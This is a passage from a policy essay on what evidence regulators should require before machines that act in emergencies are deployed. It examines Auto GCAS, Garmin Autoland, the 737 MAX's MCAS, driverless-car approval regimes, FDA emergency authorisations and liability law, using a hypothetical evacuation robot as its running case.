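By 2019, Auto GCAS had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft, according to figures cited by Altunkaya and Özkol. They also cite a projection that it would save nine pilots and 11 aircraft over the F-16's remaining years of service. The system had nearly reached the projected number of pilots within five years. The FAA VAIL Project says that the F-16 has had no accidents of the kind the system is designed to prevent in the more than eight years since it was installed.

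That claim can't cover every F-16 that has hit the ground. In April 2018, a pilot with the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, passed out during a manoeuvre and died in the crash. The claim may be based on a narrower definition of an accident, or it may exclude flights where the system was unavailable.

The saves are still unusually good evidence, because there is little doubt that a plane diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would have crashed if the computer had not pulled up at the last moment. It is harder to know what would have happened without intervention in most building fires.

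Ground collision avoidance is harder in civil aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System (2025)* evaluated a version that NASA had designed and tuned for a small private aircraft. In simulations of over 60,000 conditions, it prevented 98.5% of crashes. The researchers also calculated when the system would have taken over during more than 8,000 recorded flights, totalling over 3,000 hours. It would have done so unnecessarily on more than 30% of the flights, especially near airports.

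That is roughly one interrupted flight for every 75 minutes in the air. The system passes the test of avoiding the ground but fails the test of not interfering, which ranks higher. If a developer had published only the 98.5% figure, the system would have looked ready. The researchers concluded that it needs more tuning.

Other designs may do better. Altunkaya and Özkol's method works without the path prediction, and in simulations of an F-16 it prevented 849 of 850 crashes with no unnecessary interventions. With one failure in 850 trials, the true failure rate could be almost 0.6%, and that estimate applies only to dives like the simulated ones.

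### Garmin Autoland

Autoland is designed to land a plane when the pilot has collapsed. A passenger can press a button to start it, or it activates automatically when it detects the pilot is no longer responding. It then chooses an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, radios air traffic control, lands, stops on the runway and shuts down the engines. Garmin introduced it in 2019, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified it in May 2020, on a single-engine Piper.

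Certification was based on tests and engineering analysis, because the system had not yet been used in a real emergency. Test pilots could switch it on in a working aircraft, let it land, and take over themselves if something went wrong. Engineers could also work out what would happen if a sensor or computer failed. The system relied partly on technology already in use, such as autopilots and satellite-guided approaches.

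These tests were realistic because landing is much the same task whether the pilot is unconscious or just watching. Fear among those on board does not affect how the aircraft flies, whereas evacuees' fear may change how they respond to a robot.

Autoland was first fully used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, more than five years after certification. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. According to the aircraft's owner, Autoland engaged automatically because the pressure had fallen too far, and the pilots left it on because the situation was complex. Sweeney and Ali (2025) report in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* that the plane landed safely near Denver.

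During the flight, the system radioed air traffic control to report "pilot incapacitation", but both pilots were conscious and ready to take over. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* had to correct an early report that a pilot had passed out. The system had activated in a real emergency, but it reported a likely explanation as a fact.

The mistake seems to have done no harm. Controllers would probably rather clear a runway for a healthy crew than be told too late about an unconscious one. But a similar mistake by an evacuation robot could be dangerous. If it told firefighters that a floor was empty because it had detected nobody there, they might not search it. The developer should test the robot's messages to rescuers as thoroughly as its routes.

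One success is very little evidence of Autoland's failure rate. The pilots could have saved the aircraft if Autoland had failed, so no real emergency has yet shown that it can rescue people who can't fly. More than 1,700 aircraft have Autoland, but at one full use every five and a half years, it would take over 300 years to collect the 59 successes needed to show a failure rate below 5%. A regulator that required evidence from real emergencies would have kept Autoland out of service indefinitely.

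Its approval also has limits, since Garmin says the system does not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems, jammed controls or no fuel. A passenger can't be expected to know this, but a regulator can consider it when deciding what the tests need to cover.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up when it was already high. MCAS moved the tail to bring the nose down, so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. It was not a rescue system, but it is relevant here because it acted by itself in a rare situation and because its approval depended on what people would do if it went wrong.

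US certification rules grade each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and require worse failures to be less likely. Boeing graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That grade made it acceptable for MCAS to rely on only one of the aircraft's two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

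The grade depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the unwanted movement of the tail, but not to the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. Congressional investigators later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic.

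On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On 10 March 2019, the same system contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157 people.

Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time during development, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. In 2020, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the increase, although some of the FAA's flight-test staff had.

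There are good reasons to delegate. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, the FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to check everything, and most airliners certified this way have been very safe. But the people reviewing MCAS worked for a company that wanted to finish the aircraft quickly and avoid expensive pilot training. Delegation is much riskier when the reviewers' employer benefits from a particular answer and the regulator may not learn of design changes.

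The months between the crashes also show how hard it can be to withdraw a machine. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

The FAA allowed the MAX back into service in November 2020. Boeing's new software follows a rule much like the one on the F-16. MCAS now compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose gets too high, and pilots can always overpower it.

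Boeing could have tested the pilot assumption more strictly without much difficulty. If 299 ordinary airline crews had faced the full set of alarms in a simulator and all had recovered, Boeing could have been 95% confident that fewer than 1% of crews would fail. Given what happened to its own test pilot, Boeing would probably have found the problem after testing far fewer crews.

### What the tests could and could not show

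In each case, testers could recreate the situation the machine would have to handle. The difficulties often came from how people around it behaved or from what happened after testing ended.

| System | What made testing practical | What approval missed or could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Defibrillators | Recorded heart rhythms, and patients already undergoing heart procedures | Hidden design faults, and neglected devices in public places |
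| Auto GCAS | Simulated and real dives, with the ground's height known in advance | How pilots of other kinds of aircraft would react to interruptions |
| Autoland | Landings in healthy aircraft, with a pilot ready to take over | How well it works in a real emergency with nobody able to fly |
| MCAS | Flight simulators that could reproduce a faulty sensor | How crews respond to many alarms at once, and the effects of a late design change |

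The harm from a mistake also differs greatly. A defibrillator can hardly make things worse for someone whose heart has stopped, so it made sense to keep existing models on sale during the review. Passengers on a 737 MAX were almost certain to arrive safely without MCAS, and an MCAS error could destroy the whole aircraft, so the system had to be almost free of errors to do more good than harm.

An evacuation robot is more like a defibrillator for someone trapped on a smoke-filled floor who doesn't know where the stairs are, but more like MCAS for the hundreds of people who could have followed the exit signs. If one robot serves both groups, a regulator can't justify accepting weak evidence by considering only the person who was trapped.

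These machines also depend on people to different degrees. A defibrillator needs someone to attach its pads, but it can withhold a shock when none is needed. Auto GCAS was designed to work when the pilot does nothing. MCAS depended on pilots to correct its mistakes, and Boeing assumed they would without testing this properly. The developer of an evacuation robot would be doing the same if it assumed that people sent the wrong way would notice and turn back, and the smoke experiments suggest that many would not.

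Late changes caused problems with both defibrillators and MCAS. Defibrillator makers altered parts without having to tell the FDA, and Boeing made MCAS four times as powerful without making sure the right people at the FAA knew. A regulator can prevent some of these problems by requiring its approval before any change that affects safety, as the FDA now does for defibrillators. This also delays good changes, including urgent repairs and replacements for parts that are no longer available. For those repairs and replacements, the FDA offered to work with defibrillator makers individually while they waited for approval, but it required them to include any new features in their applications.

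## What must developers prove under present rules?

Few emergency robots need approval as strict as that for defibrillators and aircraft systems. A carmaker can put some driverless cars on American roads without first showing the federal government that they drive safely. The maker of an evacuation robot can probably install one without showing any authority that it finds the right exit. The main rules differ in when developers must provide proof and who judges it.

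| Rule | When proof is due | Who judges it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car safety standards | Before sale | The manufacturer, subject to later checks | In force, with no standard for driving software |
| US exemption for unconventional cars | Before commercial use | The federal road-safety regulator | Zoox has one until July 2028 |
| UN and EU rules for automated driving | Before sale | A government approval authority | In force |
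| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Before self-driving use | The transport secretary | Passed in 2024, full operation planned for late 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Before sale | An outside body for some self-learning safety functions, usually the manufacturer for the rest | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Before sale | Often the developer | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
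| California permits | Before each stage | Two state agencies | In force |
| US emergency use authorisation for medical products | Before use, at a lower standard | The FDA | Available in declared emergencies |
| Liability | After harm | The courts | In force |

### Self-certification in the United States

Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules, and the regulator checks afterwards, if at all. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets performance requirements for American cars, and carmakers certify that their vehicles meet them, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. These requirements cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but none yet tests how well software drives. A driverless car with ordinary controls can therefore meet them all and still drive badly. NHTSA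 can force a recall if it later finds a safety defect.

Amazon's Zoox builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. It needed a federal approval that Waymo's current cars do not, according to TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. A company can therefore avoid having to convince the regulator first by keeping a steering wheel, even if nobody uses it.

In July 2026, NHTSA exempted Zoox from requirements for brakes, wipers, lights and rear visibility, among others. The exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years and ends on 31 July 2028 (Federal Register, 2026). NHTSA granted the exemption because it found that the vehicle is, overall, at least as safe as a car that meets every standard.

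That test compares the vehicle with another car and does not measure whether the software drives better than a person. Aletihad (2026) reports that NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison told Reuters that the vehicle's systems exceed the equivalent requirements for an ordinary car, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would behave properly. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA can change the exemption's conditions or withdraw it. The agency will also issue operating authorisations that can widen as the technology matures.

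NHTSA therefore judged the equipment beforehand and will judge much of the driving afterwards. Shortly before the exemption, Zoox recalled its software over a problem navigating in heavy smoke, according to TTNews.

### The audit of Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab, which also lacks fixed manual controls, complies with all applicable standards. It began carrying paying passengers in the car in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles and says the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its judgment that some standards do not apply to the car.

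One standard requires a foot control for the brakes, which the Cybercab lacks. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed removing that requirement for driverless cars, but existing standards stay in force until it finishes revising them. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, said the agency had made clear through the Zoox case that it expects developers to apply for exemptions (Bode, 2026, *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*).

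On 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that the company had to answer under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, says up to $139 million is at stake. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got about four, and answered by the new deadline of 30 October. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that the public version of the response contains a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential.

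The audit has no known outcome. EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reports that NHTSA had not announced that it had found a violation by 23 October, and Rivers reported no such finding two weeks later. Meanwhile, Tesla aimed to deliver Cybercabs to a few customers by the end of the year.

An earlier case suggests that the audit might never settle whether Tesla's certification was lawful. Zoox also certified its own vehicles at first, and NHTSA began investigating in 2022. Just Auto reports that three years later the agency gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides, which effectively ended the investigation. Even a ruling against Tesla would concern pedals and mirrors and reveal little about how well the Cybercab drives.

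### Bills that would require a safety case

Congress has not passed a law requiring a safety case for driverless vehicles. Two bills would do so, in different ways.

The SELF DRIVE Act would make manufacturers prepare a safety case for each version of an automated driving system and hand it over on request, but they would not need approval before sale. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the draft would also stop states from banning the sale of a vehicle whose maker had such a case. A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Debbie Dingell, one of its two original sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against it, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports.

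The BUILD America 250 Act would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard for driverless trucks and buses. Manufacturers would have to show, in a safety case, that a vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. A committee approved the bill 62–2 in May (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The full House has not debated it and is unlikely to before the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026). The Democrat likely to lead the transportation committee wants to use the bill as a starting point for negotiations.

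A legal problem would remain even if Congress passed the SELF DRIVE Act. American vehicle standards must be "stated in objective terms", but Sidley points out that the draft uses words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient". A company and the regulator could read the same safety case and reasonably disagree about whether it passes.

NHTSA is working on tests of driving ability that would avoid this. Morrison wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies, and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). But developers can tune a car to pass a published list of tests, and the list may omit rare events. A safety case can cover those events, but only if its author thinks of them and a reviewer checks it carefully enough.

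### A braking rule that tests both kinds of mistake

NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking is one example of an objective test for a machine that acts in emergencies. As issued, it applies to nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. A carmakers' trade group challenged it in court in 2025.

The rule tests whether a car fails to brake when it should. In tests at up to 62 miles per hour, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that is stationary, slowing or moving more slowly. It must also brake for pedestrians at up to 45 miles per hour, in daylight and in the dark. In May 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would extend these protections to cyclists and motorcyclists, according to Consumer Reports.

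The rule requires tests for false activation in two situations that could cause a sensor error: driving over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and driving between two parked cars. In both tests, automatic braking must not add deceleration of more than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity to any braking by the driver.

A manufacturer therefore can't pass with a car that brakes at every shadow. But passing tests in only two situations is weak evidence of how often a car will brake needlessly on ordinary roads. A car that does so once every 100,000 miles would probably pass both tests. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so if every car had that rate, there would be about 30 million false activations a year. To show that the rate is low, a manufacturer would have to drive the car long distances as well as test it on a track.

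An equivalent rule for evacuation robots could require testers to close exits at random and check that the robot avoids them, then produce a little harmless smoke, such as from burnt toast, and check that the robot doesn't evacuate the building.

### Approval before sale in Europe and Britain

European carmakers need approval from a government authority before they sell a new type of car. Many countries outside Europe use the same UN regulations and accept one another's approvals.

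UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It requires them to cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Engineers can test whether a system meets this version of "do no harm". In one of the regulation's models for a car cutting in front, a competent driver takes 0.4 seconds to notice the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If that driver could have avoided the crash, the system must avoid it too.

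In January 2026, a UN working group endorsed a much broader draft for automated driving that would require safety cases and monitoring in use. Its parent body was due to vote on the draft that June.

The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety argument, audits how it manages safety, and has the vehicle tested on tracks and roads. As adopted, the rules allowed only small series of up to 1,500 cars of one type a year. They give one death per ten million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable risk, which at 30 miles per hour is one per 300 million miles.

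No manufacturer could demonstrate that figure by driving before approval. To be 95% confident, it would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. That would take 1,500 cars, each running 12 hours a day, between four and five years. The authority therefore has to rely on the rest of the safety argument and on reports made after the cars are in use.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each self-driving vehicle needs authorisation from the transport secretary. The government must write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The act also makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. The government scheduled permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and plans to have the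 whole system running in the second half of 2027.

### Which rules cover an evacuation robot?

Among present rules, the EU Machinery Regulation probably comes closest to requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 and applies to most machines with moving parts. Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves, but an outside body must assess any safety component or built-in system that uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to ensure a safety function.

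Both parts of that test can be disputed. A developer might freeze a robot's trained vision model before sale and argue that its behaviour no longer evolves. Machinery law also deals mainly with dangers that the machine itself creates, such as crushing someone's foot. A bumper that stops the robot clearly serves a safety function in that sense, but it is less clear that choosing an exit does, because the danger comes from the fire. An outside body might therefore examine how the robot avoids running into people without examining where it takes them.

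The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Most of those duties were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year set later dates:

- 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as AI that decides which emergency calls firefighters answer first
- 2 August 2028 for AI that forms a safety component of products already under EU safety law, such as lifts.

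The list of uses does not include leading people out of a building. An evacuation robot might still have counted as a product with an AI safety component, but the amendments leave AI in machinery largely to the Machinery Regulation.

In the United States, building owners do not appear to need federal approval to install an evacuation robot. Workplace rules require employers to keep exit routes clear, and local fire officials, who enforce similar codes, could object to a robot parked in a corridor. But these rules do not cover the most important harm, that of a freely moving robot leading everyone to a locked door. Wagner's demand would therefore be a mostly new requirement.

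### Staged release in California

Under staged release, deployment starts small and supervised and expands only as evidence accumulates. California has applied this approach to driverless cars longer than almost any other place. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permits from the California Public Utilities Commission.

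Each stage can reveal problems while few people are exposed to them, but the amount of driving between stages may be small. Rules the DMV proposed in 2025 would require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars, far fewer than the 1.6 million crash-free miles required for Kalra and Paddock's comparison with human drivers. Testing in stages can catch frequent mistakes, but it can't establish that other mistakes are rare.

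General Motors' Cruise passed through all of them. It began testing without safety drivers in San Francisco in 2020 and won permission in June 2022 to charge for driverless rides, at first only at night and in part of the city. In August 2023, the commission let it charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The fire department had objected after logging 55 cases that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work.

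Less than two months later, on the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and followed its usual procedure of pulling over to clear the road. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, before stopping again with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

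A human driver might also have hit the woman, but few people would then have driven on. The software could not tell whether somebody was under the car, and it pulled over as if after a scrape, which was a terrible choice with her there. The mistake was in how it behaved after an emergency had begun, which is the main thing an evacuation robot has to get right.

Testing with safety drivers was unlikely to reveal this fault, because the driver would presumably have stopped the car from moving again. Testing without them was also unlikely to reveal it. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles before it changed the software. Its cars had driven about five million miles without anyone at the wheel, so at the estimated rates, the chance of such a crash over that distance was between 5% and 39%.

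A simulation could have found the fault far sooner if it had included a person trapped under the car, a reasonable case to test because drivers do sometimes trap people they hit. The mileage requirement for each stage would have worked better if developers had also had to test every car on a list of emergencies, in simulation or on a closed track.

The permits made it easier to withdraw the cars. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, and Cruise then recalled all 950 of its cars. The DMV said Cruise had not initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this, but it later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators. A regulator that relies on the company for evidence can withdraw a machine quickly only if the company is honest or someone else can supply the evidence.

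### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

Robotaxis still have trouble around emergencies, though Waymo's record on ordinary crashes has stayed good. In July 2026, Morrison called on companies to fix problems that had led their cars to interfere with first responders. He said emergency crews do not bring extra people to move a driverless car, and called the situation "not acceptable", according to Claims Journal. Waymo had also recalled thousands of cars and suspended motorway trips after some cars drove through construction zones at speed.

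San Francisco officials took their own complaints to Washington that month. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, mentions traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during power outages. The best-known outage, in December 2025, darkened traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that staff could not answer quickly.

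Asking a person for help is a good backup when one driverless car can't handle a situation, but it works much less well when the same event affects the whole fleet. Evacuation robots with a remote operator would have the same weakness, since a fire alarm would make every robot in the building request help at once.

Crash statistics also miss much of the harm at emergency scenes. If a stalled robotaxi delays a fire engine by two minutes and somebody dies in the burning building, the death isn't counted because there was no crash. Nobody publishes a reliable rate for such delays, or a comparison with human drivers, who also block fire engines. The evidence shows that these delays recur, but not whether robotaxis cause more delay overall than human drivers do.

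California has responded with rules aimed at this failure. Since July 2026, state law has let emergency officials tell a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct the cars to leave or avoid it. Police can also send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

### A lower standard in a crisis

American drug law reflects a limited version of the argument that something is better than nothing. Once the government has declared that an emergency justifies it, the FDA can issue an emergency use authorisation for a medical product it has not approved. The FDA normally requires substantial evidence that a drug is effective, but for an emergency authorisation the evidence only has to make it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective".

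The product's known and potential benefits must also outweigh its known and potential risks, the disease must be serious or life-threatening, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. Patients must normally be told that the product is unapproved and that they may refuse it. The FDA can require monitoring and can revoke the authorisation when the evidence changes.

The record from the COVID-19 pandemic is mixed:

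- Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, got an authorisation in March 2020 on the basis of laboratory results and small studies. The FDA revoked it 11 weeks later. In the British RECOVERY trial, 27% of hospital patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who did not, a difference that could be chance.
- Antibody tests went on sale that spring under an even looser policy, which let makers check their own tests and notify the FDA. After many inaccurate tests had reached the market, the FDA began requiring makers to apply for authorisation.
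- For vaccines, the FDA asked for much more than the legal minimum, including large trials and at least 50% effectiveness. In a trial with about 43,000 participants, Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine prevented 95% of cases, and it received an authorisation in December 2020.

The most successful of these products had the strongest evidence beforehand. Their speed came largely from running trials quickly and reviewing the results immediately. The hydroxychloroquine decision also did limited damage because evidence arrived fast. Within a few months, RECOVERY compared patients who received the drug with patients who did not, more than 4,700 in total, which was possible only because so many people were ill.

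An untested evacuation robot would fail these conditions in most buildings. Exit signs and alarms are usually an adequate alternative, and a building is not under a declared emergency when its owner is choosing a robot. If owners got permission anyway, a wrong decision would not be discovered quickly because fires are rare. A similar rule would make more sense after an earthquake, in a damaged hospital whose lights and alarms no longer work. Rescuers might then use a guide robot that had done well in unfinished trials, provided that they told people the trials were unfinished, watched the robot closely and removed it when normal protection returned.

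### Liability instead of approval

Developers could also deploy what they like and pay for any harm. The economist Steven Shavell set out when this works in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. It needs no regulator to tell it which precautions those are. Shavell compares liability with regulation on four points:

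- Who knows more about the risk. If the firm understands its machine better than a regulator does, liability lets it use that knowledge.
- Whether the firm can pay for the harm.
- Whether victims are likely to sue and win.
- What each system costs to run. Courts act only when harm has occurred, while a regulator has to examine safe products too.

The first and last points often favour liability. A developer usually knows far more about its robot than a fire inspector does. But rare disasters and small firms make the other two points more important.

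Suppose a test costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The disaster would cause $500 million in harm, so the test prevents $5 million of expected harm and is worth doing. A firm with $1 billion would pay for it. A start-up with $50 million can't lose more than that, so the test saves it only 1% of $50 million, or $500,000. That is less than the test costs, so the start-up would do better financially to skip it. With these numbers, liability gives a firm a financial reason to run the test only if the firm has more than $200 million to lose.

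Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer checks the robot and charges more for a dangerous one. The insurer then does much of a regulator's job and faces the same shortage of evidence. If it charges all firms the same price, they have even less reason to test their robots.

The rarity of fires also weakens the threat of a lawsuit, because a robot's maker may have closed by the time the robot encounters one. Even if the company survives, the managers who chose to skip the tests will often have left.

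Victims' families may also be unable to prove that a robot caused the death. Suppose a robot raises the risk of death from 4% to 6%. It then causes two of every six deaths, so each family can show only a one-in-three chance that the robot was to blame. A court that requires a probability above one-half would award them nothing. If the robot raised the risk to 9%, the probability would be five in nine, and the firm might have to pay for every death. Good logs would help a court identify the deaths the robot caused, which is one reason to require a logging system before deployment.

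A revised EU directive makes such claims somewhat easier for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant must still show that the defect or link is likely.

Liability can also make a developer too cautious. The developer of the robot that saved two people and killed Ruth might have to pay her family a large sum, while the people the robot saved owe the developer nothing. A negligence rule reduces this problem because the developer pays only if it was careless. Courts then have to decide which tests a careful developer would have run, and they would probably consult the same standards a regulator would use.

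The Cruise case suggests that firms may fear losing permits and public trust more than paying compensation. Cruise reportedly settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million. Losing its permits and the public's trust cost far more than that. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the company, and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

Shavell concluded that neither safety regulation nor liability is sufficient alone when firms may be unable to pay or may escape suit, and that good policy often uses both. American law combines the two differently for different machines. A carmaker that meets every federal standard can usually still be liable for a defective design. For medical devices, the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that full premarket approval blocks most state-law claims that a device's design was unsafe. Devices cleared because they are similar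 to one already on the market get much less protection. A defibrillator maker that gives the FDA more proof before sale therefore faces less risk in court afterwards, and patients depend more on the FDA to judge that proof correctly.
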